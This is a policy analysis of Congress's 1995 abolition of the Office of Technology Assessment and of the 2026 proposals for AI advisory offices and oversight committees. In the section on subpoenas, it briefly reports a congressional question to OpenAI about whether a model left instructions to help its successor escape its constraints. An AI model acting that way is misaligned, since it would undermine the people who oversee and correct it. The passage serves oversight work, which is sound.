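A better assessment schedule would fit the dates when Congress has to act anyway. OTA's Board and its director could start studies without a request from a committee, so the agency did not always have to wait for a chairman to anticipate a bill, though Russell Peterson's attempt to set OTA's priorities himself was unpopular. The Joint Committee had a firmer timetable, because the AEC could not get its money each year until the committee had reported a bill. If Congress made CAISI's authorisation annual, analysts would know months ahead when members would ask about AI, and could finish a new edition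 of the indicators the week before.

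## Why Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment

An agency funded one year at a time can lose all its funding in a single year, as OTA did in 1995. A majority of the House voted to continue OTA's work, but the agency closed three months later.

### A new majority that wanted to start with Congress

In November 1994 Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years. Their platform, the Contract with America, promised fewer House committees and a one-third cut in committee staff. According to Graves and Schuman, the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, was also looking for a congressional agency to abolish, because that would give Republicans the moral authority to make deeper cuts in the executive branch. OTA was the easiest target. It received less than 1 per cent of the legislative budget, and the committees that used it were losing staff.

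The Heritage Foundation, which had published Warner's attack on OTA in 1984, made this case openly at a House hearing in April 1995. Its witness, David Mason, wanted Congress to abolish OTA even though he said it did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies.

Ron Packard, a California Republican, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the annual bill for Congress's own spending. The bill that reached the House in June had no money for OTA. The committee's report suggested that CRS or GAO could take over any functions worth keeping, and that the National Academy of Sciences, universities and private institutions could supply the rest. Packard introduced the bill on 21 June and said that if the whole federal budget shrank in the same proportion as the bill's spending, the deficit would fall by $133 billion in a year (Congressional Record, 1995).

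### Three votes in two days

Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, offered an amendment to give OTA $18.6 million. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who had run the glassmaker Corning, then proposed a cheaper version. It would move OTA into CRS, with $15 million and about 140 of its 190 jobs. (Colleagues called Houghton the chairman of OTA's Board, although the House never formally appointed its Board members that year.)

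The House first chose Houghton's version of the amendment over Fazio's by 228 to 201, then rejected the amendment itself by 213 to 214. Some members evidently preferred Houghton's plan to Fazio's but wanted neither.

Democrats were furious because the chairman had announced the result while two of their members stood at the front of the chamber with their voting cards. The chairman denied closing the vote improperly. The next morning the Republican leadership still defended the count but agreed to hold the vote again, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). Packard warned members that the Speaker "very strongly does not support this amendment". They adopted it by 220 to 204 (Congressional Record, 22 June 1995).

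The House rejected the transfer at first but adopted it the next day. The Congressional Research Service's history of OTA states that the transfer did not pass, though it also quotes a Senate committee report that correctly describes the House as having adopted it.

Nearly every Democrat and about thirty Republicans voted for the transfer. Eight of the Republicans, including Houghton, came from New York. Henry Hyde of Illinois, a leading conservative, also voted for it. He had argued that the plan would "downsize to the bone" without losing OTA's function.

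### How the House's decision disappeared

The Senate committee rejected the transfer, writing that CRS and OTA had quite different purposes and methods and that merging them would substantially harm CRS. Connie Mack, the Florida Republican who managed the Senate bill, wanted OTA gone, and the Senate Republicans as a group had already taken the same position. On 20 July Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, offered an amendment to save the agency. The Senate voted 54 to 45 to table the amendment, which killed it, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from COSSA's newsletter for social scientists.

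Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on one bill. Such negotiations often end in compromise, but the House's chief negotiator, Packard, had already promised to "fight to shut it down in conference". On 27 July the negotiators agreed to close OTA. They also took back the $15 million the House had added to CRS and restored the money that Houghton's plan had taken from the Library of Congress.

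The House could now only accept or reject the whole bill. On 6 September, it gave each side ten minutes for debate. Jim Moran, a Virginia Democrat, protested that without OTA, Congress would rely more on well-paid lobbyists (Congressional Record (1995), 6 September), but the House passed the bill.

OTA closed on 29 September, the last working day of the fiscal year. The day before, its chairman thanked the more than 200 people who worked there in a statement titled *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995). On 3 October President Clinton vetoed the bill, objecting that Congress was funding itself before it had finished the rest of the budget. He was not trying to save OTA, and called the bill "a disciplined bill" that he would have signed in other circumstances. Congress passed an identical bill a few weeks later, and Clinton signed it on 19 November. It included $3.6 million to wind up the agency,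 and that money ran out by February 1996.

### What the closure saved

OTA cost about $22 million a year. Packard said that $133 billion would take the country three-fifths of the way to a balanced budget, which puts the full gap at about $220 billion. Closing OTA therefore covered about one ten-thousandth of that gap.

Congress also had room to keep the agency. Packard's bill was $26.6 million below the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, so even Fazio's more expensive amendment would have fitted. Houghton's version would have made the bill slightly cheaper, because it gave CRS $15 million and took $16.6 million from the rest of the Library of Congress. Voting against it did not reduce the total, so the 204 members who did so on 22 June were protecting the Library, following their leaders, or trying to close OTA on principle.

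But members could sincerely support a symbolic cut. The same Congress was about to make decisions on Medicare, student loans and heating aid for poor households, and members of both parties thought they should give something up first. Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, told the Senate that OTA was "a luxury". Someone who believed voters would accept cuts only from a Congress that had cut its own spending had a reason to close OTA even if it was well run. Mason made this argument, and it fits the record better than any claim about the $22 million itself.

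OTA's defenders pointed to the money they said it had saved. James Walsh, a New York Republican, credited its review of a Social Security plan to buy computers with saving $368 million, enough to run OTA for almost seventeen years. Senator Grassley credited its warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body set up to subsidise substitutes for oil, with saving another $60 billion. The $60 billion is hard to accept, because falling oil prices in the 1980s would have weakened the case for synthetic fuel without any report. The $368 million is more plausible, though other people presumably also had doubts about the computer purchase.

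### Duplication and late reports

Packard's main argument on the floor was that other agencies did the same work. He pointed out that CRS had a science division and GAO had scientific staff. The complaint dated back to at least 1979, when Jim Sasser, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate's equivalent subcommittee, said colleagues kept telling him that OTA repeated other agencies' studies.

In the debate on the amendments, however, Packard did not name any OTA study that another agency had repeated. The House committee thought CRS could do OTA's work. The Senate committee also helped to close OTA, but it insisted that CRS was too different to absorb the agency and thought CRS would suffer if it tried.

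The other agencies also had no spare capacity, as David Skaggs, a Colorado Democrat, pointed out in the debate. The final bill supported his point, since it held CRS's budget level and began a 25 per cent cut to GAO over two years. If Congress had believed that OTA's work was necessary and that these agencies could do it, it would have made sense to give them some of OTA's funding.

Packard also said that some reports had arrived too late to be of value, and that OTA had refused to study the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending billions on it. Slowness was a fair criticism, but it was a reason to change how OTA worked rather than abolish it. Fazio had invited the new majority to reform the agency, and Houghton's plan would have given them the chance.

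OTA could also be reasonably quick. In September 1994 Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, asked it what a new wiretapping law would cost telephone companies, because the industry and the FBI disagreed. He had preliminary results by the following June and expected the final report in July. Answering this question about prices and equipment would therefore take ten months, about half as long as a full assessment.

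### Bias, and the Speaker's view of advice

Many Republicans still resented OTA's missile-defence reports, and some thought its staff leaned left. Graves and Schuman accept that both feelings mattered but rank them far below the wish for a symbolic cut. The debate supports their ranking. Packard was the only member who spoke against the two OTA amendments on 21 June, and he never accused the agency of bias. He said it had done "a good job" with "good, solid professionals". But members don't always give their real reasons in public, and it is easy to praise an agency that is about to close.

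The timing is also odd if bias was the main concern. Republicans gave up OTA just as they gained the power to choose its questions, having taken over the committee chairs in both chambers in January 1995. Resentment may explain why few of them wanted to use that power.

Another explanation is that Gingrich, who was enthusiastic about science, reportedly thought members could consult scientists directly, without an agency in between. Packard recalled that the Speaker had called this the "cyber" Congress. Parts of the House committee's bill fit Gingrich's view. The Library of Congress was the only agency to get more money, for a project to put its collections online, and the committee directed members to universities and private institutions for advice.

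But access to more experts doesn't help a member decide which of them is right. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, warned that without OTA members would be more at the mercy of special interests, who would arrive with "their own tailored explanations". Nobody replied that members could do the job themselves. Gingrich's view of advice may therefore better explain why he was willing to lose OTA than why he chose to close it.

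### Support that did not last

OTA had more support in Congress than its abolition suggests. It won 220 votes in the House and 45 in the Senate, and Republicans such as Ted Stevens, Grassley and Houghton spoke warmly in its favor. But few members cared enough about OTA to oppose a bill they otherwise liked.

Tim Roemer, an Indiana Democrat, voted for Houghton's amendment in June. In September he announced that he would support a legislative spending bill for the first time in his career, and listed the cut to OTA among the "tough choices" that had persuaded him. Lee Hamilton, another Indiana Democrat, had also voted for the amendment. Six days after Roemer's announcement, Hamilton (1995) listed the shrinking of OTA among several "worthwhile reforms" in *Congressional Reform*, a newsletter to his constituents. The bill then still included the transfer to CRS, so this was consistent with his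 vote, but it was not a strong defense of OTA.

The White House science office called closing the Office of Technology Assessment shortsighted, but by late summer nobody expected Clinton to prevent it with a veto, according to Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*.

The Library of Congress had stronger support than OTA. The Librarian, James Billington, telephoned Packard twice in the day before the vote to oppose Houghton's plan. Packard could then tell members that the plan would eliminate 306 jobs, shorten the hours of the public reading rooms and cut cataloguing by a quarter, which would affect libraries across the country. OTA's supporters chose to take the money from the Library because it was the only agency getting an increase, but this meant they had to fight a popular institution.

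Even a tiny office could have this kind of support. When the House debated cutting the American Folklife Center, which had about twelve staff, John Spratt of South Carolina recalled that he had once voted against it and returned to his office to a call from a constituent who chaired its board. Spratt said he "learned in a hurry". OTA's advisers were distinguished people spread across universities and companies, so probably few members ever received such a call about OTA.

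This result fits poorly with Bruce Bimber's theory that an agency serving rival politicians is safest if it takes no side. Neutrality did keep most members from becoming hostile to OTA, but they could still abandon it without any immediate loss to themselves.

### Why the other agencies survived

The same bill treated Congress's other agencies very differently:

| Agency | Regular work for Congress | What the final bill did |
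|---|---|---|
| OTA | Long studies, mostly for committees | Closed it |
| General Accounting Office (GAO) | Audits and reviews of federal programmes | Cut $75 million, and planned a 25 per cent cut over two years |
| Congressional Research Service (CRS) | Research and answers for any member | Held its budget level |
| Congressional Budget Office | Cost estimates for bills | Added $1.1 million and 13 jobs |

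Size helps an agency survive budget cuts. GAO lost more than three times OTA's entire budget in one year, yet it remained the largest of Congress's four support agencies, with 3,677 staff in 1996, down from 4,572 two years before. A cut that halves a small office may leave too few people to do the job.

But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the Congressional Budget Office had only 218 staff in 1994, about as many as OTA when contractors are included. Like OTA, it had angered supporters of missile defence. Yet its budget grew, because Congress had passed a law a few months earlier against unfunded mandates, which are federal orders that states and cities must pay for themselves. The law let members formally object to a bill that imposed more than $50 million of these costs, which first had to be estimated. William Clinger, a Pennsylvania Republican, told the House that the law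 depended on the Budget Office's estimates. He won the office more money by arguing that Congress had just given it more work.

It might be unwise, but members could vote on a telecommunications bill without an OTA report, whereas they could not easily apply their own new rule without a Budget Office estimate.

CRS answered requests from individual members, so even a new representative could use it. The same representative could not start an OTA study, and members who had never asked for one had less reason to miss OTA's work. The large class of Republicans elected in 1994 had to decide whether to keep OTA soon after they arrived.

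### Parliamentary offices in Europe

John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, told the House that other nations were just beginning to recognise the value of this kind of advice. The European Parliament had started its technology assessment programme in 1987, Britain had set up its Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology in 1989, and Germany had set up its parliamentary office in 1990. All three still exist, and the British and German offices have been through several changes of government.

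One possible reason is the form of government. In Britain and Germany, the party or coalition with a majority also runs the ministries, whose experts write most of the important bills. A parliamentary office mostly helps members ask better questions about those bills, so a new government has little reason to close it. Congress writes its own laws and can defeat a President's programme, so technical advice to Congress can change policy. OTA's missile-defence reports mattered because Congress could cut the programme's budget.

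This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The European Parliament has no government majority in the British or German sense, yet its office also survived. Denmark, which has a parliamentary system, ended public funding for its Board of Technology in the early 2010s. Daily usefulness probably matters too. The British office is best known for briefings of a few pages for members of both houses, while OTA was best known for reports that could run to hundreds of pages. There are too few cases to separate the two influences, and none of the European offices faced a new majority that had promised to shrink the legislature itself.

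### What Congress did without OTA

Peter Blair, OTA's historian, found that Congress at first asked the National Academies for more studies, but that its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. The initial rise suggests that OTA had met a need the remaining agencies did not, which is further evidence against the charge that it duplicated their work. The fall is harder to interpret. Congress may have decided it needed less advice than it had thought, or found the Academies a poor substitute, because they tend to recommend one course of action while members often want to compare several. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor, took the second view and added that university research seldom reaches Congress at the right time or in a form that busy generalists can use.

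Packard had suggested that Congress could hire private firms to do the work. Contractors could have written individual studies, but replacing the whole office with a private company was less promising. According to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, OTA gave its reports to the public at the same time as to Congress, so a private successor would have had to find customers for something that had been free.

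Committees also lost in-house expertise in the same period. House committee staff fell from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,306 in 1996, and Senate committee staff from 1,094 to 929. CRS shrank from 835 people to 729, although its budget had stayed level. Graves and Schuman argue that lobbyists, trade associations and think tanks filled the gap. Their staffing figures show the size of that gap, but not how much influence these groups gained.

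### An AI office and the next change of majority

An AI office for Congress would face some of the same risks. Its founding law would not protect it, because Congress closed OTA by ending its funding and never repealed the law that created it. Funding the office for several years at a time would help only a little, because Congress can take back money it has already granted. It took back $650,000 of OTA's 1995 funding earlier that year, before the vote on closure.

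The Budget Office's experience suggests giving an AI office a task that Congress needs done before it can act. The House could allow any member to object to a bill on frontier AI until the office published a two-page assessment of whether existing tests could measure what the bill required. A bill that banned models "capable of serious cyberattacks" would have to wait until members knew which test would decide that and how reliable it was. To close the office, new leaders would also have to change this procedure.

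An office that could hold up a bill would make enemies that OTA never had. It would annoy the bill's sponsors, and AI companies, which spend heavily on lobbying, might try to influence the two pages or argue for abolishing the requirement. The Budget Office has survived similar complaints for decades, partly because both parties find its estimates useful when they are in opposition.

The office should also answer short questions from any member within a few days, even if this leaves its staff less time for long studies. This matters most for the minority. House Republicans chaired no committees from OTA's founding until January 1995, so under OTA's rules a senior minority member who wanted a study had to ask the Democratic chairman to request it. When Republicans could request studies themselves, their leaders were already looking for an agency to close. If minority members can use an AI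 office from its first year, some of them will know what it does for them by the time their party controls its budget.

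## What Congress has now and what is proposed for AI

Congress has rebuilt part of the technology assessment capacity it lost in 1995, inside one of the agencies that Packard had suggested could take over OTA's work. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics office. The office had 49 staff then and has more than 100 now, while OTA was legally capped at 143 in its last decade. Comparing these numbers slightly overstates GAO's capacity for this work, because its office also audits federal science programmes, which OTA did not do.

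### What GAO and CRS can do

A committee can ask GAO for a full technology assessment much as it once asked OTA. GAO's specialists also write two-page explainers and answer committees' technical questions. In 2021 GAO published a framework for checking whether federal agencies use AI responsibly. It has also published assessments of machine learning in medicine and, in 2024 and 2025, of generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

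The 2025 assessment covered the effects of generative AI on people and the environment. GAO reported that companies generally did not disclose how much energy and water their systems used, and its analysts could not get the figures. GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, and its head, the Comptroller General, can go to court to enforce it. GAO could therefore examine how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and whether it has enough staff for the job. But GAO has no general right to see test results that a company has kept to itself.

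The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions from any member and keeps both the question and the answer confidential, whereas GAO publishes most of its work. This privacy is useful with a subject like AI, because a senator can ask CRS what "fine-tuning" means without admitting at a hearing that they don't know. But CRS works mostly from published material, so it is much better at explaining a company's safety report than at checking it.

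### The 2019 study

In 2018 Congress asked for an outside opinion on whether these agencies were enough. The next year the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that Congress chartered to advise on running the government, favored strengthening GAO and CRS over reviving OTA. It also proposed a small advisory office to help committees find and hire scientists.

OTA's history supports much of this advice. A few dozen scientists inside a large agency are harder to abolish than a small separate agency, and they can start work without waiting for a director, a building and a board. However, in 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget almost in half. The proposal did not become law, but if it had, the science office would have had to compete with GAO's auditors for the remaining money.

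In 1972, Charles Mosher had argued against relying on GAO because it examined things after the fact. An auditor checks whether an agency did what it was supposed to do, but a legislator writing rules for AI often has no agreed standard to start from and needs to know what next year's models may do. GAO now does forward-looking studies, which weakens Mosher's objection, but its reputation still rests on audits. An analyst who has spent a year auditing CAISI may also find it harder to get frank technical help from its staff.

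GAO's science office has doubled in size since the study, so Congress has followed at least part of the advice. The 2026 proposals come from people who think Congress needs to go further.

### The bill to bring back OTA

Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, and OTA still appears in the laws on conflicts of interest for federal employees, workplace rights in Congress and the House child care centre. In principle, Congress could reopen the office just by funding it. In 2019, House appropriators put $6 million for OTA in their spending bill, but the final law left it out.

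The latest attempt to replace OTA is H.R. 10946, a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology, which Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced in late October (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who helped write the FRONTIER Act, is a co-sponsor, along with three Democrats, including Sean Casten. The office would report on important trends in science and technology and would have to answer questions within two weeks. It would coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work.

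The two-week limit responds to the complaint that OTA was slow. Meeting it would require enough staff, but the bill does not set a budget. The most recent request for a revived office was $6 million, roughly an eighth of OTA's last full budget after inflation. If each employee cost $200,000 in salary, benefits and office space, $6 million would pay for thirty people. If twenty of them were analysts and each of the 535 members of Congress asked one question every three months, each analyst would have to answer about two questions a week and would have little time left to study trends.

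Some of the staff might be scientists and engineers on leave for up to a year from universities, research groups or industry. They would have worked with recent AI systems, which a permanent civil servant may not have done for some time, but they would also expect to return to their employers within months. An engineer on leave from an AI company would know more than almost anyone in Congress about how that company tests its models, and would have a reason not to embarrass it. The office could still use such people if permanent staff wrote the final answers.

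The bill had about two months to pass when Takano introduced it, and similar bills had failed in earlier Congresses. If it does not pass by 3 January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again. The new majority may be more receptive than the old one, but only one of Takano's four co-sponsors is a Republican, while about thirty House Republicans voted to save OTA's work in 1995.

### A permanent science office at GAO

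The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) is a draft bill that follows the 2019 study's preference for building on GAO. Congress created the commission to study biotechnology and national security, but the draft also covers AI and other technologies. GAO's science office currently exists at the Comptroller General's discretion. The draft would establish the office in law for ten years, after which Congress would have to renew it.

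Any member or committee could ask the office for help. At the start of each Congress, it would have to tell every member which subjects it could analyse. OTA never had to do this, so the Republicans elected in 1994 had little reason to know what it did. The office could also give classified briefings and hire experts outside the usual civil service rules.

The draft bill would only authorise $13.4 million a year, so the appropriations committees could provide less, or nothing. The summary that the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published with the draft states instead that the bill would appropriate the money. It is also unclear whether the sum is the office's whole budget or an addition to it. If each employee costs $200,000, the present staff of more than 100 already cost over $20 million a year, so $13.4 million would shrink the office if it were the whole budget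 and makes more sense as an addition.

GAO would have to list the office separately in its budget request. Supporters could then see at once if someone cut the office to protect funding for GAO's auditors, but members looking for something to cut could also find the office easily. OTA also had a separate budget line.

Much of the draft's wording closely follows the law that governs CRS, and both provide for "complete research independence and the maximum practicable administrative independence". The draft would have GAO's scientists write short memoranda on the purpose of legislative proposals and what Congress had done about similar ones, which is CRS's everyday work. For an AI bill, it would be more useful to a chairman if CRS explained the legislative history and GAO's engineers checked whether the tests in the bill could measure what they were supposed to.

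The draft would give GAO no new right to information from companies. It would also bar the office's fellows, who could serve for up to two years, from disclosing "commercially valuable information" or including it in published work. This might make AI companies more willing to talk to the office. But the draft does not define "commercially valuable information", and a company could argue that almost any unflattering test result has commercial value.

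No member of either chamber has introduced the draft. In its summary, the commission invites members to sponsor it. The draft also needs correcting, because its authorisation runs until a date given in a subsection that contains no date.

### A science adviser for Congress

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), the second draft, takes up the 2019 study's other idea, the advisory office, under the same name. It would create a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would appoint the adviser for a renewable five-year term, from a list of three people at CRS and three at GAO's science office. The deputy would come from the other agency.

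The adviser's office would answer questions from committees and members, help committees recruit technical staff and keep a database of science fellows who could work in Congress. It could also lend staff to a committee, as federal agencies did for the Joint Committee. Many committees would probably benefit more from one permanent employee who understood AI than from a collection of reports.

Executive agencies would have to give the adviser any information the adviser requested, unless a law forbade it. The adviser would have to know what to ask for, as the Joint Committee did with most agencies. CAISI could also refuse to hand over a company's test results, citing the rules on confidential business information. Congress could deal with this by adding a sentence that expressly allowed the disclosure.

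Two other provisions would allow the influence that critics of congressional fellowships worry about. Industry leaders would contribute to monthly briefings for members and staff, and the office could use unpaid volunteers. An AI company could easily spare an employee to volunteer, but a small university laboratory probably could not. The draft does not require the office to balance the briefings or publish who pays its volunteers.

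The adviser would also be easier to remove than to appoint. A resolution of either chamber would be enough, so a party that won only the House could dismiss an adviser whom the Senate still trusted. In Bimber's terms, the adviser would serve rival masters, but any one of them could end the job. (A slip in the draft makes this worse. It tells the leaders to carry out the paragraph on removing the adviser within 90 days, when it plainly means the one on appointment.)

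This draft does not specify a budget. The POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that works on modernising legislatures, has also proposed a technology office for Congress, so support for new technical staff extends beyond the biotechnology commission and OTA's old defenders.

### Proposals for an AI committee

None of these offices could force an AI company to hand over a document, but a committee with subpoena power could. Four Democratic senators called for a new one in 2026. Most of them want a select committee, which one chamber can create by its own vote for a particular subject.

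*Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for such a committee in September. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, gives the most detailed version of the proposal. Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Senate's leaders after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned of an industry-wide rush to build AI that improves itself. He wants a committee that starts in January 2027, with bipartisan membership and leadership, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation. He argued that Congress did not have to settle experts' disagreements about timing or probabilities before responding.

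John Hickenlooper of Colorado made a similar request to party leaders on 19 November (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted a select committee to work alongside the existing ones, and said it would also help to position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. Politicians ordinarily write such things to party leaders, but Republicans would have little reason to join a committee with that purpose. Gallego's insistence on shared leadership is a better start, though it leaves open how subpoenas would work. If both leaders had to agree, either party could protect a company it favoured, but if the majority could act alone, the minority might see every subpoena as partisan.

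Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Van Hollen replied with a plan that included a bipartisan joint committee to develop legislation, stronger oversight by existing committees and the return of OTA (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). The week before, he had said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. Schumer's spokesperson answered that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs and other Democrats on an AI agenda for January.

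On 1 December Democrats elected Schumer majority leader over Van Hollen, and both men said they were ready to work together, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The result probably makes a joint committee less likely, because Schumer's approach relies on the chairs who would lose influence to one. It does not rule out a select committee. On 20 November the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating the fastest way to set rules for AI.

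The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank close to the Democratic Party, also recommends a joint panel, specifically for automated AI research, in which AI develops better AI. Gallego's proposal is much broader, covering jobs, children, elections and energy as well as safety. A narrow panel would threaten the jurisdiction of fewer committee chairs and could learn one subject well, though a handful of companies might hold most of the facts it needed.

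*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed a Politico report that House Democrats were preparing a select committee with subpoena power in case they won control, as they since have. They already have a party commission on AI. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, describes its task as building policy expertise "in partnership with the innovation community" and the relevant committees. The commission can gather ideas, but it has no Republican members and cannot compel anyone to testify. There is also a new House AI caucus, but caucuses are voluntary groups of members that cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor.

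### What a subpoena would add

House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August 2026. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that one of the questions was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. The Democrats also wanted AI executives to testify under oath, but as the minority they could not compel this without the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson.

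That changes on 3 January 2027 even if Congress creates no new committee, because Democrats will then control the existing ones. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the technology investigations that members have promised, including those into AI companies, data centres and chip exports. The advantage of a select committee would therefore be members and staff who worked on AI all year, rather than the subpoena. Other committees would return to their usual business after a hearing or two.

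A subpoena also differs from the Joint Committee's right to be "fully and currently informed" because it gets only documents that someone already suspects exist. A company that had discovered a dangerous ability in an unreleased model could say nothing until asked, and might never be asked. None of the committee proposals includes a standing duty for companies to report to the committee, although Amodei's outline would require them to disclose serious incidents.

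### The proposal to copy the Joint Committee in 2004

Congress has considered reviving the atomic model before. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission proposed that Congress fix its weak oversight of intelligence by either creating a joint committee like the old one on atomic energy or giving a single committee in each chamber the power both to authorise and to fund intelligence agencies. Congress adopted neither proposal. The Senate did end the term limits on its intelligence committee, which let members build the kind of experience Holifield had on atomic energy.

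The Congressional Research Service wrote its history of the Joint Committee in response to that proposal, and its findings give several reasons to doubt the idea. The committee owed its power as much to personalities, circumstances and other members' lack of interest as to its statute. A law could give a new committee jurisdiction over AI but could not recreate that lack of interest, and AI now touches every standing committee in the Senate, as Van Hollen acknowledged.

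Congress also lost the legislative veto in 1983, when the Supreme Court struck it down, so it can no longer block a military atomic agreement by resolution, as it could when the committee existed. Waiting periods remain lawful, so Congress could still, for example, require an agency to notify a committee thirty days before approving the release of a model. If that committee objected, Congress would need to pass a bill to block the release and get the President to sign it, or override a veto.

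Congress now has four joint committees, which cover taxation, the economy, printing and the Library of Congress. None of them sends bills to the floor, but the Joint Committee on Taxation is still a useful model. Its staff of economists, lawyers and accountants works for both parties, the law lets it see confidential tax returns, and members of Congress need its revenue estimates to write tax bills. Its ten members come from the House and Senate tax committees, so it does not take power from them. An AI panel built the same way could see confidential test results on behalf of the committees that write AI laws, without competing with them for bills. It would be much weaker than the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, so Congress would be more likely to accept it.

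### Comparing the proposals

The entries on capture and survival are judgements based on what happened to the two earlier bodies. Supporters of the proposed joint committee have settled few of its details.

| | GAO office (Tech FUTURES) | New OTA (H.R. 10946) | Science adviser (Tech CONNECT) | Senate select committee | Joint committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Federal agencies' records; company data only if offered | OTA's 1972 law allowed subpoenas; a successor would need the same | Agency information on request, unless a law forbids it | Subpoena, including to companies | Whatever its founding law or resolution grants |
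| Expertise | More than 100 staff already | New staff, some on leave from other jobs for up to a year | Small office led by people from CRS and GAO | Staff it hires or borrows | Same, serving both chambers |
| Secrecy | Classified briefings for members who ask | OTA did classified studies, with delays over publication | No provision for classified work | Closed hearings for its members | Closed hearings; one group hears secrets for both chambers |
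| Resistance to capture | Good; independence written into law | Fair; depends on who controls hiring | Weaker; industry briefings and unpaid staff | Depends on who gets the seats | Same, with more risk if rival committees lose their role |
| Speed | Can start now | Answers in two weeks, once it has staff | Adviser due within 90 days of the law passing | Could start in January 2027 | Slower; both chambers must agree |
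| Likely survival | Best, inside a large agency | Poor, if it has no regular task members need | Poor; either chamber can remove the adviser | Probably temporary | Better if a law creates it |

The committees do best on access and the GAO office does best on expertise and survival, so they would work better together. A select committee could subpoena a company's test results, and GAO's engineers could help members interpret them. Congress could pass either proposal first. The choice between GAO's office and a new OTA is harder, because they would compete for the same money and many of the same scientists.

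### The objections

Cost is the weakest argument against these proposals. Funding both the GAO office at $13.4 million and a new OTA at $6 million would cost less than $20 million a year. By comparison, Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in a single quarter of 2026. A better objection is that legislative budgets are tight, so new money for scientists may come from elsewhere in Congress's own budget. In 1995 it came from the Library of Congress, which opposed the move.

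The charge of duplication is more serious now than in 1995, when Packard could not name a study that another agency had repeated. GAO now writes technology assessments on the subjects a new OTA would cover, including AI. If Congress passed all the current proposals, a member could ask CRS, GAO, the new office and the science adviser about the same hacking test, and might keep only the answer that suited the party. H.R. 10946 would require coordination, but agencies that depend on members' goodwill have some reason to take on popular questions that another agency is already answering. Some overlap would be worth paying for, such as having two teams separately check a company's claim about its safeguards, but a second copy of the same introduction to machine learning would add nothing.

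Supporters of a new OTA can reply that GAO's audits and science advice do not mix well, and that an office reporting to its own board would not lose out to auditors. This is a fair point about independence, but GAO's science staff has doubled since 2019, which suggests that audit work has not deprived it of resources so far.

A select committee raises a different concern about duplication, because existing committees already have power over commerce, security, energy and labour. Their chairs would have to share witnesses, staff and press attention with a panel that might expire in two years. Companies could also face the same demand for documents from several committees at once. The chairs have a personal interest in this argument, but they are right that a committee that only makes recommendations depends on them to turn those into law.

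The hardest objection to answer is that members do not much want technical advice. Bills to restore OTA have failed in successive Congresses, and requests to the National Academies rose only briefly after OTA closed. Kevin Kosar has said Congress could "just hire" skilled people, but committees with money for staff could already have hired more of them.

There was some evidence of change in late 2026. Senators competing to lead their party made AI oversight part of the contest, and one promised to bring back OTA. But members can become more eager to be seen acting on AI without becoming more interested in reading careful reports about it. CRS and GAO could help Congress tell the two apart by reporting how many questions about AI they receive and how many they delay or turn down. A long queue at both agencies would show that members want more help than they are getting. Without a queue, a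 new office would have to find members who wanted its work, and OTA never found enough of them.
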